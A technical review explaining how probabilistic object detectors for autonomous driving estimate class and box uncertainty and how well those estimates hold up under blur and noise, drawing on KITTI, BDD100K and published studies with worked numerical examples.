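# Uncertainty-aware object detection for driving under blur and noise: the evidence from KITTI, BDD100K and corruption benchmarks

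## Detectors, driving datasets and the measures used to score them

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and drawing a rectangular box around each one. In a car, the detector is a neural network that takes one camera frame and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Other software then uses this list to plan and brake.

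Camera frames are often blurred or noisy, because long exposures at dusk smear anything that moves and low light produces grain. An uncertainty-aware (or "probabilistic") detector estimates how far off the class and box of each detection may be. Most experiments on whether these estimates stay informative under blur and noise use a standard detection pipeline, a few public datasets (KITTI and BDD100K matter most here), and a small set of measures.

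### From image to scored boxes

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) divides a detector into a base network, a detection head and a post-processing stage. The base network turns the pixels into feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers. Each cell summarises a patch of the image, including its edges, its textures and whether it contains something wheel-shaped. The head turns the feature maps into candidate boxes with class scores, and post-processing discards most of them.

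*Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues, 2023) uses EfficientDet, a detector that lays five grids of different fineness over the image. An input of 1024 × 512 pixels gives 10,912 grid cells, each holding several template boxes called anchors. With the usual nine anchors per cell, the detector starts from about 98,000 boxes, while the street may contain ten cars. For each anchor, the detector predicts two corrections that shift the centre and two that change the width and height. The corrected width is w = exp(ŵ) · wₐ, where wₐ is the anchor's width and ŵ is the correction, so an anchor 64 pixels wide with a correction of 0.2 becomes a box about 78 pixels wide.

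The head also gives each candidate a raw number z for every class. Detectors commonly convert these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k), which makes them positive and add up to 1. The highest class probability then serves as the confidence score.

Since neighbouring anchors respond to the same car, the next step removes duplicate boxes, which it identifies by how much they overlap. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes are each 100 × 50 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 4,000 square pixels and together cover 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. The usual procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set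 limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Finally, the detector reports only the boxes that score above a confidence threshold.

Detectors differ mainly in how they find candidates. A one-stage detector, such as EfficientDet, RetinaNet or YOLO, predicts classes and boxes for the whole grid in a single pass. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that might contain an object of any class, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The standard example is Faster R-CNN, which *Coreset Selection for Object Detection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes in these terms. A transformer detector, such as DETR, fills a fixed number of slots with objects from the whole image. It generally doesn't need to remove duplicates, because training pairs each object with exactly one slot.

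### KITTI and BDD100K

KITTI is the older and smaller of the two datasets. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes how a Volkswagen station wagon with four cameras and a laser scanner recorded the data in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days between 26 September and 3 October 2011, always in daytime. The detection benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images with 80,256 labelled objects, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*. Images measure roughly 1240 × 376 pixels after correction for lens distortion. Objects in the recordings are labelled with eight classes (car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and a remainder class), but the benchmark's overlap rules cover only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Annotators also marked how much of each object is hidden by something else, and Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues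 use three levels of this label (fully visible, less than half hidden and more than half hidden).

KITTI counts as clean for several reasons. Its cameras had a global shutter, which exposes all pixels at the same instant and so avoids the skew that cheaper cameras give to moving objects. The team stored the images without lossy compression. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun report in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* that their selection algorithm favoured images with many unobstructed objects facing in varied directions. The data paper mentions night, tunnels, fog and rain only as plans for future recordings. KITTI is only relatively clean, however, because the colour cameras, which supply the detection images, have lower resolution and are less sensitive to light than the greyscale ones, according to the data paper.

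How the images are split affects nearly every KITTI result in the uncertainty literature. The organisers score the test images on their own server and tell people testing minor variants of a method or doing student projects to use a split of the training set instead. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, for example, held back 20% of the training images for validation. The organisers made sure that no driving sequence contributed to both the official training and test sets. Unless researchers take the same care when they split the training set, near-identical neighbouring frames could end up on both sides, which would inflate the detector's score.

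Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built *BDD100K* from 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, which tens of thousands of drivers had uploaded through the company Nexar. The videos come from more than 50,000 rides in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States, and have a resolution of 720p (1280 × 720 pixels). For detection, the team labelled the frame at the tenth second of each video. The official split is 70,000 videos for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing, though *Robust Onion* (2026), a recent robustness study, counts 69,863 images actually used for training. The ten classes are person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic light and traffic sign. Each object is also labelled as occluded or not, and about half are occluded. The image border cuts off about 7% of objects, some of which are also occluded.

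Each image also has tags for weather, type of scene and time of day. The supplement to the conference version of *BDD100K* (2020) gives the counts:

| Tag | Images |
|---|---|
| Clear | 53,525 |
| Overcast | 12,591 |
| Snowy | 7,888 |
| Rainy | 7,125 |
| Partly cloudy | 7,066 |
| Foggy | 181 |
| Daytime | 52,511 |
| Night | 39,986 |
| Dawn or dusk | 7,285 |

Four in ten BDD100K images show night, compared with none in KITTI. Fog is much rarer. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found only 13 foggy images in the validation set and dropped the category as unrepresentative. The weather tags also seem somewhat unreliable, since a network that Yu and colleagues trained to predict the tags averaged only 50 to 60% accuracy across weather and scene types.

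None of these tags records blur or sensor noise, and a BDD100K frame may already contain motion blur, grain, compression artefacts and windscreen dirt in unknown amounts. This makes BDD100K closer to real driving conditions but much worse than KITTI for controlled experiments. If a researcher adds noise to a KITTI image and the detector gets worse, the added noise is almost certainly the cause.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

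To score a detector, an evaluation program matches the detector's boxes with the labelled ones. A detection is correct (a true positive) if it has the right class and its IoU with a labelled object reaches a set threshold. Any other detection is false, including a second box on an object that already has a correct detection. A labelled object with no correct detection is a missed detection. The IoU threshold varies. In KITTI it is 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so the shifted box from the earlier example, with an IoU of 0.67, would count as correct for a pedestrian but not for a car.

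The table describes an invented image with four labelled cars and five detections, judged by the 70% rule. The last column gives a predicted spread for the box edges, which is used later.

| Detection | Confidence score | IoU with nearest car | Outcome | Predicted spread (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.88 | correct | 2 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.62 | false | 9 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.81 | correct | 3 |
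| D | 0.60 | 0.00 | false | 6 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.75 | correct | 7 |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found, here 3/4 = 0.75. Box B is on the fourth car, but its IoU is below the required 0.7, so it doesn't count. Both scores depend on the thresholds, even when the detector is the same. A confidence threshold of 0.5 would drop E and lower both precision and recall to 0.50. A required IoU of 0.5 would make B correct, raising precision to 0.80 and recall to 1.

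Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a confidence threshold. The evaluation takes detections in order from the highest score and computes precision and recall after each one. For each level of recall, it takes the highest precision reached at that recall or above, then averages these values. In the example, the values are 1 up to a recall of 0.25, 0.67 up to 0.50, 0.60 up to 0.75 and 0 beyond, so AP = (1 + 0.67 + 0.60 + 0) / 4 = 0.57. The mean of AP over classes is mAP. KITTI uses 40 levels of recall. Until October 2019 it used 11, including zero, and *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) showed that this allowed a single confident detection per difficulty category to give an AP of about 9%.

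AP values from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Many studies follow the convention of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and average AP over ten overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A Faster R-CNN that Yu and colleagues trained and tested on daytime BDD100K images had an AP of 56.0% at an IoU of 0.5, but only 28.7% at 0.75 and 30.6% with COCO averaging. The leading entries for cars on KITTI's public ranking score near 98% at medium difficulty, but they are scored at a single overlap threshold and many also use a laser scanner. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same small camera detector, EfficientDet-D0, on each dataset separately. Its AP was 72.8% on KITTI and 24.7% on BDD100K, a difference they attribute partly to the lower fidelity of the BDD100K images. AP also tends to fall as a test set grows, so *Benchmarking Robustness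 in Object Detection* cut its clear, rainy and snowy BDD100K subsets to 725 images each.

A detector in a car has to run with a confidence threshold, and the best threshold can change when images are degraded. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran an unchanged YOLOv10-Nano person detector on COCO photographs with 17 artificial degradations, including blur and noise. They looked for the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It was about 0.27 on images that the detector handled like clean ones and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. Keeping the clean-image threshold reduced F1 modestly, to an average of 0.641 across the conditions, compared with 0.662 using the best threshold for each. That average can hide a larger loss under a particular condition, and a drop in AP under blur does not by itself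 show how many pedestrians fall below the threshold in use.

### Why one number per box is not enough

Detection B has a score of 0.90 and a badly placed box. This is possible because the score reflects confidence in what the object is, and B does lie on a car. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues point out that the part of a standard detector's head that predicts the box outputs four numbers with no indication of their reliability. They add that a higher score need not mean a more accurate box. A car half hidden by a hedge is plainly a car, but nobody can tell from the image where its rear end is. A distant vehicle against a bright sky can have crisp edges even when it is unclear whether it is a van or a truck. Some detectors also train the score to reflect overlap, but one number still can't indicate which edge is off, or by how many pixels.

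Feng and colleagues therefore ask for two uncertainties per detection, one for class and one for position. The class uncertainty comes from the class probabilities and is commonly summarised by the classification entropy, H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c), which is 0.69 for an even split between two classes and 0.20 for a split of 95 to 5. For position, the detector predicts each box coordinate and its standard deviation σ, which is the localisation uncertainty in the last column of the table.

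Uncertainty can also be classified by its source, separately from the previous distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, such as a hedge in front of the car or a night frame in which the dark paint and the dark road have the same pixel values. More training does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a type of vehicle absent from the training images, and suitable training data would reduce it. Suppose three copies of a detector, trained from different starting points, put the left edge of a car at pixels 98, 100 and 102, and each predicts a standard deviation (σ) of 3 pixels. The aleatoric variance is the square of the predicted σ, which is 9, and the epistemic variance is the variance of the three positions, which is about 2.7. The total variance is about 11.7, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 pixels.

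Blur and noise permanently remove information from an image, but a detector that never saw them in training has an additional problem, which training can fix. A day-and-night experiment by Yu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each effect matters, although it measured AP rather than uncertainty. A Faster R-CNN trained on 30,000 daytime BDD100K images scored 30.6% AP on daytime images and 23.6% on the rest, which are mostly night. Training on 30,000 non-daytime images raised the second score only to 25.3%, and a random mix of both raised it to 26.0%. The right training data therefore recovered about a quarter to a third of the seven-point gap. The remainder looks like a limit of the images themselves, but it is an upper estimate of that limit, since a network could learn more about night from more than 30,000 images, and streets and traffic also differ after dark.

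### Scoring the uncertainty itself

An uncertainty is calibrated if it matches the errors that actually occur. Of all detections with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. For a box coordinate with a normally distributed error, the true value should lie within one σ of the prediction 68% of the time. The usual summary for scores is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the detections into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and share correct, weighting each bin by its size:

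ECE = Σ (Nₜ / N) · |mean score in bin t − share correct in bin t|

With two bins, detections A, B and C fall in one and D and E in the other. A, B and C have a mean score of 0.88, and two of the three are correct, a gap of 0.22. D and E have a mean score of 0.50, and one of the two is correct, so there is no gap. The ECE is 3/5 · 0.22 = 0.13, and the detector is overconfident. If the required IoU is relaxed to 0.5, B counts as correct, the ECE drops to 0.07, and the same scores are now too low. A detector's ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the overlap rule. The choice of bins also matters, since five bins with one detection each would give an ECE of 0.47 under the 70% overlap rule.

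Calibration has a further weakness. A detector that attached 0.6 to every box, and was right 60% of the time, would have a perfect ECE and no ability to tell good boxes from bad. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) also rewards what Feng and colleagues call sharpness, the concentration of probability around the true answer. For a class it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector gave to what turned out to be true: 0.22 for p = 0.8 and 2.30 for p = 0.1. For a box coordinate with predicted value μ and true value y it is, up to a constant,

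NLL = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

If a predicted edge is 4 pixels off, the NLL is 8.0 for a predicted σ of 1 pixel, 3.0 for a σ of 20 and 1.9 for a σ of 4, which is the lowest value possible for that error. Both overconfidence and excessive caution raise the NLL, but overconfidence raises it much more, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. If the scores in the table are probabilities of being correct, box B alone accounts for half of the total NLL.

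The last measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The table has three correct and two false detections, which give six pairs of one correct and one false detection. The confidence score is higher for the correct detection in three of the six pairs, an AUROC of 50%. The predicted spread is larger for the false detection in five of the six, an AUROC of 83%. The example was constructed to show this difference, and how real detectors perform has to be tested.

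ECE, NLL and AUROC, as used here, are computed only over the detections that the detector reports, so they leave out objects that it misses because of blur. Suppose blur pushes the confidence of box E below the threshold, so the detector no longer reports the car under it. Recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50, but the AUROC of the confidence score rises from 50% to 75%, and that of the predicted spread from 83% to 100%, because the hardest case is no longer in the sample.

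## How a detector estimates its own uncertainty, and what theory promises for corrupted images

Negative log-likelihood can be used to train a detector as well as to score it. Minimising it produces a network that predicts both each box coordinate and its spread. Other methods run several slightly different networks on the same image and measure how much their predictions differ. Both approaches learn from the training images, so their behaviour on blurred or noisy images depends on their mathematical assumptions.

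### A variance fitted to the detector's own errors

To predict localisation uncertainty, a detection head outputs eight numbers per box instead of four: a value and a variance for each coordinate. This adds very little to the network: Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues needed 2,327 extra parameters in EfficientDet-D0, which already had 3.9 million. The harder problem is training, because nobody has labelled how uncertain each box should be. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used a loss that needs only the ordinary labels. It is the negative log-likelihood of a coordinate with labelled value y, predicted value μ and predicted variance σ²:

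L = ½ · [ (y − μ)² / σ² + ln σ² ]

The first term shrinks as σ grows, so alone it would lead the network to predict infinite uncertainty everywhere. The logarithm prevents this because it grows with σ. In practice the network outputs s = ln σ², which avoids division by zero and guarantees a positive variance.

Suppose the network predicts the same variance v for a group of similar training objects whose average squared error is E. Their average loss is ½ · (E/v + ln v), and its derivative with respect to v is ½ · (1/v − E/v²). This is negative when v is below E, zero when v equals E and positive above it, so the loss is smallest when the predicted variance equals the expected squared error. If the rear edge of half-hidden cars is off by 2 pixels half the time and by 6 pixels the other half, E is (4 + 36)/2 = 20 and the best σ is √20, or about 4.5 pixels. The network can learn that half-hidden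 cars tend to have large errors, even though it can't predict the error on a particular car.

Kendall and Gal call the method learned loss attenuation because it also reduces the influence on training of objects with a large predicted spread, including some with wrong labels. The gradient of the loss with respect to a predicted coordinate is proportional to (μ − y)/σ², so doubling σ cuts the gradient to a quarter for the same error.

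The variance also reflects mistakes in the labels, since the loss compares a prediction with a label and not with the real car. *Labels Are Not Perfect* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses KITTI's laser scans to estimate how uncertain the dataset's three-dimensional box labels are. A car's length, for example, is hard to label when the laser reached only the side facing the scanner.

A more serious weakness is overfitting. Meyer and Thakurdesai (2019), in *Learning an Uncertainty-Aware Object Detector for Autonomous Driving*, pointed out that the loss falls to minus infinity as the error and the predicted spread both approach zero. A network that nearly memorises its training boxes can therefore keep lowering the loss by predicting ever smaller spreads, which will be too small for new images. They used a laser-based detector and a Laplace distribution, which uses the absolute error instead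 of the squared error, but the Gaussian loss has the same flaw. To prevent this, they treated each label as a distribution with its own spread and trained the network to match it, so that the loss is lowest at the label's spread instead of at zero. This raised mAP from 75.9% to 77.7% with their best settings, but assuming a spread of half a metre for every label lowered it to 67.2%.

### What the fitted variance does under blur

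σ² is guaranteed to match the expected squared error only on average over the training images. If those images are sharp, the loss never compares σ with the errors that blur causes. The network still outputs a σ for a blurred car, but it extrapolates that value from what it learned on sharp images.

In a hypothetical example, the predicted edge of a car is typically off by 4 pixels on sharp images, and the network predicts a σ of 4 pixels. Blur then triples the error to 12 pixels.

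| Image | Error (pixels) | Predicted σ (pixels) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4 | 4 | 1.89 |
| Blurred, σ rises slightly | 12 | 5 | 4.49 |
| Blurred, σ rises with the error | 12 | 12 | 2.98 |

Some increase in the loss is unavoidable, because greater uncertainty about position raises the loss even when σ is accurate. The rest of the increase, from 2.98 to 4.49, comes from overconfidence. With a σ of 5, an error of 12 pixels is 2.4 standard deviations, and under a normal distribution errors at least that large occur only about 1.6% of the time. A braking system that kept a margin of two standard deviations would leave 10 pixels, which is too little to cover the 12-pixel error.

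However, the σ in the example did rise, from 4 to 5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an AUROC comparing blurred boxes with sharp ones would be perfect if the blurred box had the higher σ in every pair. Uncertainty can therefore still help pick out the worse boxes even when it is far too small to serve as an estimate of the error in pixels.

Kendall and Gal tested networks on unfamiliar scenes rather than blurred images. They trained one network to estimate depth on Make3D, a dataset of outdoor scenes, and another to label every pixel of road scenes from the CamVid dataset. They then ran both on indoor photographs from NYUv2. The epistemic columns come from Monte Carlo dropout, explained below, and units differ between rows.

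| Task | Aleatoric, familiar scenes | Aleatoric, indoor scenes | Epistemic, familiar scenes | Epistemic, indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.485 | 0.461 | 2.78 | 4.87 |
| Pixel labelling | 0.111 | 0.264 | 0.00136 | 0.0118 |

They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set, while epistemic uncertainty does. The depth results fit this, but the aleatoric measure for pixel labelling more than doubled. The slight fall in aleatoric uncertainty for depth may partly reflect a real difference between the scenes, since rooms are shallower than outdoor scenes and the predicted variance was larger at large depths.

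Harakeh and Waslander (2021), in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, came closer to the opposite conclusion. The detectors they tested predicted higher box variance for false detections on photographs containing none of the training classes than on familiar photographs. A learned variance can therefore rise on unfamiliar images, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will or determine by how much.

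Harakeh and Waslander also found that, below an IoU of about 0.5, the uncertainty predicted by RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN went down as the boxes got worse. A detector computes the box loss only for candidate boxes matched to a labelled object. In these two detectors, the matched candidates mostly have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9, so training on ordinary images provides few examples of worse boxes for fitting the variance. DETR, which trains on candidates across the whole range of overlap, did not have this problem. If blur pushes boxes below an IoU of 0.5, the uncertainty estimates of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN may be unreliable for this reason alone, apart from any effect of the image's unfamiliar appearance.

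### The energy score as a training objective

Harakeh and Waslander proposed replacing the Gaussian loss with the energy score. To compute it, draw many random boxes from the predicted distribution (they used 1,000) and measure two average distances:

ES = mean distance from a random box to the labelled box − ½ · mean distance between two random boxes

The first term favours distributions close to the label, but on its own it would always make zero the best σ. Subtracting the second term corrects this. Like the negative log-likelihood, the energy score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. The two scores differ in how they treat wrong distributions. The table adds the energy score to the earlier example of a coordinate that is 4 pixels off.

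| Predicted σ (pixels) | Negative log-likelihood | Energy score (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Unlike the likelihood, the energy score penalises the σ of 20, which is too large, more than the σ of 1, which is too small. Because the likelihood is more lenient towards large values, training with it on many badly placed candidate boxes encourages a large σ for every box. Harakeh and Waslander observed this on COCO photographs, where DETR and RetinaNet predicted larger spreads for both good and bad boxes when trained with the likelihood than with the energy score. Switching to the energy score raised DETR's mAP from 37.1% to 40.0% and cut the calibration error of its boxes from 0.051 to 0.007. The switch made almost no difference for Faster R-CNN, which trains on few badly placed boxes.

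Replacing the likelihood with the energy score corrects overly large σ estimates that reduce accuracy on clean images, but those estimates may happen to cover the larger errors on blurred ones. The energy score is still averaged over training images, so it constrains σ on blurred images no more than the likelihood does. Harakeh and Waslander warn that training with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee good uncertainty estimates.

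### How uncertainty changes the size of the box

In an anchor-based detector such as EfficientDet, the predicted σ applies to the corrections and not yet to pixels. For the centre of the box the conversion is simple, because the correction is multiplied by the anchor's size, and so is its σ. Width and height pass through an exponential, which stretches the upper side of the distribution more than the lower. If the correction to the width is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a box from an anchor of width wₐ has a width that follows a log-normal distribution, with

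mean width = wₐ · exp(μ + σ²/2)

standard deviation = mean width · √(exp(σ²) − 1)

In the earlier example, an anchor 64 pixels wide with a correction of 0.2 became a box 78 pixels wide when uncertainty was ignored. With a σ of 0.2, the mean width is 1.02 times 78 pixels, or 80 pixels, with a standard deviation of 16 pixels. With a σ of 0.6, the mean width is 1.20 times 78 pixels, or 94 pixels, with a standard deviation of 62 pixels. The larger σ therefore raises the mean width by 14 pixels, even though the network's central estimate of the correction is still 0.2.

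A detector that correctly raised σ on a blurred image could lose AP as a result. If the box was exactly right before the enlargement and σ is 0.6 for both width and height, the enlarged box has 1.43 times the area. Its IoU with the car is then 0.698, just under the 0.7 that KITTI requires.

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues noticed that the mean always enlarges the box, while the usual loss fits μ alone. They added σ²/2 to the predicted correction during training as well, so that the network learns a smaller μ where σ is large. This works where the network has learned to compensate, but on a blurred image σ might rise without μ falling, and the box would still grow. A detector could avoid the problem by reporting the median width, exp(μ) · wₐ, which doesn't depend on σ.

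### Class probabilities and entropy

Classification entropy needs no extra output, because a detector with a softmax already predicts a distribution over classes. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-likelihood of the correct class. As with the variance, this loss is lowest on average when the prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data. For example, if seven in ten similar-looking distant vehicles are vans and three are trucks, the best prediction is 0.7 for van. Feng and colleagues therefore count softmax probabilities trained this way as a form of aleatoric uncertainty.

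Their behaviour under blur depends on the raw class numbers z. Suppose the number for "van" exceeds the one for "truck" by 3, which gives a probability of 95% and an entropy of 0.19. If blur weakens the evidence and halves the difference, the probability falls to 82% and the entropy rises to 0.47, as it should. But noise could also create a texture that shifts the difference to −3. The detector would then report a truck with 95% probability and the same entropy of 0.19. Cross-entropy training on clean images does not rule out either outcome.

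### Monte Carlo dropout

Since one network's predicted spread may fail on unfamiliar images, another option is to check whether different networks agree. The version that takes the least computation uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same image through the network repeatedly, with different units missing each time. Feng and colleagues report that 10 to 50 passes are typical, and Kendall and Gal used 50.

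For box coordinates, the detector calculates the epistemic and aleatoric variances from the passes in the same way as from the three detector copies in the earlier example. But the predicted variances may now differ between passes, so the detector averages them. For classes, it averages the probabilities and computes the entropy of the average.

Object detection also requires deciding which boxes from different passes belong together. Feng and colleagues describe two solutions. One runs non-maximum suppression on each pass and then groups the remaining boxes by overlap. The other averages the outputs at each anchor before removing duplicates.

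The theoretical case for dropout is Bayesian. A Bayesian method averages predictions over all settings of the network's weights, weighting each setting by its plausibility given the training data (the posterior distribution). Settings that give similar predictions on the training data may give different ones on an unfamiliar image, which should raise the estimated uncertainty. The posterior is too complicated to compute for a large network, so dropout samples from a crude approximation to it. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), these samples stay close to a single solution and tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

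A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the last layer computes a coordinate as a weighted sum of unit outputs, Σ wᵢhᵢ. If dropout removes each unit with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, the variance of the sum is

p / (1 − p) · Σ wᵢ²hᵢ²

This expression depends on how strongly the units respond, not on how many training images resembled the current one. Blur weakens edges, and if this halved every hᵢ, the dropout variance would fall to a quarter of its value even as the box became less reliable. Real networks have many layers, some of which rescale their inputs, so blur could either raise or lower the variance.

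Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the method on problems small enough to check. They trained networks to fit a wavy curve, leaving a gap in the middle of the training data. Two Bayesian reference methods became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout variance stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in an untrained region and was no more uncertain there. The result shows that dropout carries no general guarantee, but these networks were tiny, so it doesn't show that dropout fails in a detector. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points made the uncertainty look more like that of the Bayesian methods.

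### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually about five, with the same architecture and training data but different initial weights and a different order of training examples. The formulas are the same as for dropout, with networks in place of passes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, though part of their advantage disappears when they are compared with well-calibrated single networks. The usual explanation for their success is that separately trained networks converge to distinct solutions. Training time, memory and computation all grow in proportion to the number of networks.

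For classes, disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two networks both give 50% to van and 50% to truck, both quantities are 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, because the image is ambiguous but the networks' predictions are the same. If one gives 95% to van and the other 95% to truck, the average prediction is still 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.69, but the individual entropies are only 0.20, so the disagreement is 0.49.

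*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) explains what this quantity measures. It splits epistemic uncertainty into a part due to randomness in training and a part due to the particular sample of training data, and shows that an ensemble captures only the first. In the paper's classification experiments the first part was usually larger, which helps to explain why ensembles work. The theorems assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true class probabilities exactly, and they apply in the limit of very large training sets. There is no reason to expect the first assumption to hold when a detector trained on sharp images is used on blurred ones.

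Even a perfect measure of disagreement would miss errors that all the networks share. The networks learned from the same sharp images, so blur can shift their estimates in the same direction. In the earlier example, three networks put a car's edge at pixels 98, 100 and 102. Suppose that image was sharp and the true position is 100, but blur then smears the edge to the right and the networks put it at 110, 112 and 114. Their average is now 12 pixels off, but the variance between them is still 2.7. Adding this to a predicted variance of 25 raises σ from 5 to 5.3 and lowers the loss from 4.49 to 4.26, whereas a σ of 12, equal to the error, would give 2.98.

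A better approximation to the Bayesian posterior does not solve the problem either. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, studied small image classifiers, using compute-intensive sampling to get close to the true posterior. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, such a classifier's accuracy was over five percentage points higher than an ordinarily trained network's. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, it scored 44%, against 69% for the ordinary network. Noise and blur were among the corruptions that reduced its accuracy most.

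Izmailov and colleagues trace this to weights that the training data never constrained. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero. Any weight attached to such a pixel is multiplied by zero throughout training, so the data don't constrain it and Bayesian sampling leaves it random. When noise makes the corner pixels nonzero, these random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training pushes unused weights towards zero, so the noise has little effect. The same happens with other fixed relations in the training data, such as two pixels that are always equal, because noise breaks the relation. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy here, but random weights might well also make the sampled networks disagree more. The uncertainty could then rise appropriately, although the prediction would be much worse.

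*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) compares the two practical methods, Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble, on CIFAR-10 photographs with added Gaussian noise. Both methods' accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% as the noise went from mildest to strongest, and their uncertainty scores also got worse. Dropout was slightly more accurate than the ensemble under moderate and strong noise. The study tested classifiers on tiny images, so the figures don't carry over to detectors.

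### Recalibration after training

If a detector's uncertainties are consistently too large or too small, one can correct them afterwards without retraining it. This requires a calibration set of labelled images that the detector did not train on. The simplest correction multiplies every σ by the same factor s. Under the Gaussian loss, the best factor satisfies

s² = average of (error / σ)²

Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues also tried choosing s to bring s · σ as close as possible to the size of the actual errors, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme errors or wrong labels. For class probabilities, the equivalent is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers z by one constant before the softmax. This changes the detector's confidence but not which class gets the highest probability.

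Isotonic regression is more flexible than a single factor but needs more data. It sorts the calibration boxes by predicted σ and fits the non-decreasing curve closest to their actual errors. For example, if boxes with predicted σ of 2, 3, 6 and 9 pixels have errors of 1, 4, 3 and 8, the method replaces the out-of-order 4 and 3 with their average, giving corrected values of 1, 3.5, 3.5 and 8. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues extended this by fitting separate curves for each class and coordinate, and by dividing σ and the error by the size of the object so that large vehicles didn't dominate. The method has no data to fit above the largest σ in the calibration set. If the software extends the last value, as is common, further increases in σ under blur don't change the corrected uncertainty.

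Both corrections assume that the images in use resemble the calibration images. When they don't, recalibration can make the uncertainty estimates worse. Suppose a detector predicts a σ of 8 on sharp images where the typical error is 4. Calibration gives s = 0.5, which halves σ to 4 and lowers the loss on sharp images from 2.20 to 1.89. On blurred images the same detector predicts a σ of 10, close to the typical error of 12, and the loss is 3.02. Applying the same factor cuts σ to 5 and raises the loss to 4.49. The overestimated uncertainty in this example is realistic, since Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that EfficientDet overestimated its box uncertainty on both KITTI and BDD100K.

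Conformal prediction, a related method, does have a mathematical guarantee. For any detector, it uses errors on the calibration set to choose an interval wide enough to contain the true value with a set probability, such as 90%. But Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the guarantee requires calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Calibrating on sharp images and driving in blur violates this requirement. The guarantee is also only an average over all images, so intervals could contain the true value 95% of the time on sharp images and 50% on a small blurred minority and still meet a 90% target.

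Adding blurred images to the calibration set helps only partly. The detector in the earlier example predicts a σ of 4 for errors of 4 on sharp images and a σ of 5 for errors of 12 on blurred ones, so σ needs to be multiplied by 1 on sharp images and by 2.4 on blurred ones. With equal numbers of each, the best single factor is 1.84, which gives a σ of 7.4 on sharp images, almost twice what it should be, and 9.2 on blurred ones, which is still too small. Isotonic regression could separate the two groups here because their σ values differ, but it could not separate a sharp distant car from a blurred nearby one with the same σ. Training the detector itself on blurred images is more promising in principle, because σ is then fitted to the errors that blur causes. Even so, σ² would match the expected squared error only for the kinds and strengths of blur in the training set.

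## Controlled tests of detection quality under added blur and noise

In a controlled corruption test, researchers digitally blur labelled images or add noise to them, then run the same detector on the original and altered images. These tests measure how much detection quality falls and for which objects. A useful uncertainty estimate would have to rise as detection quality falls.

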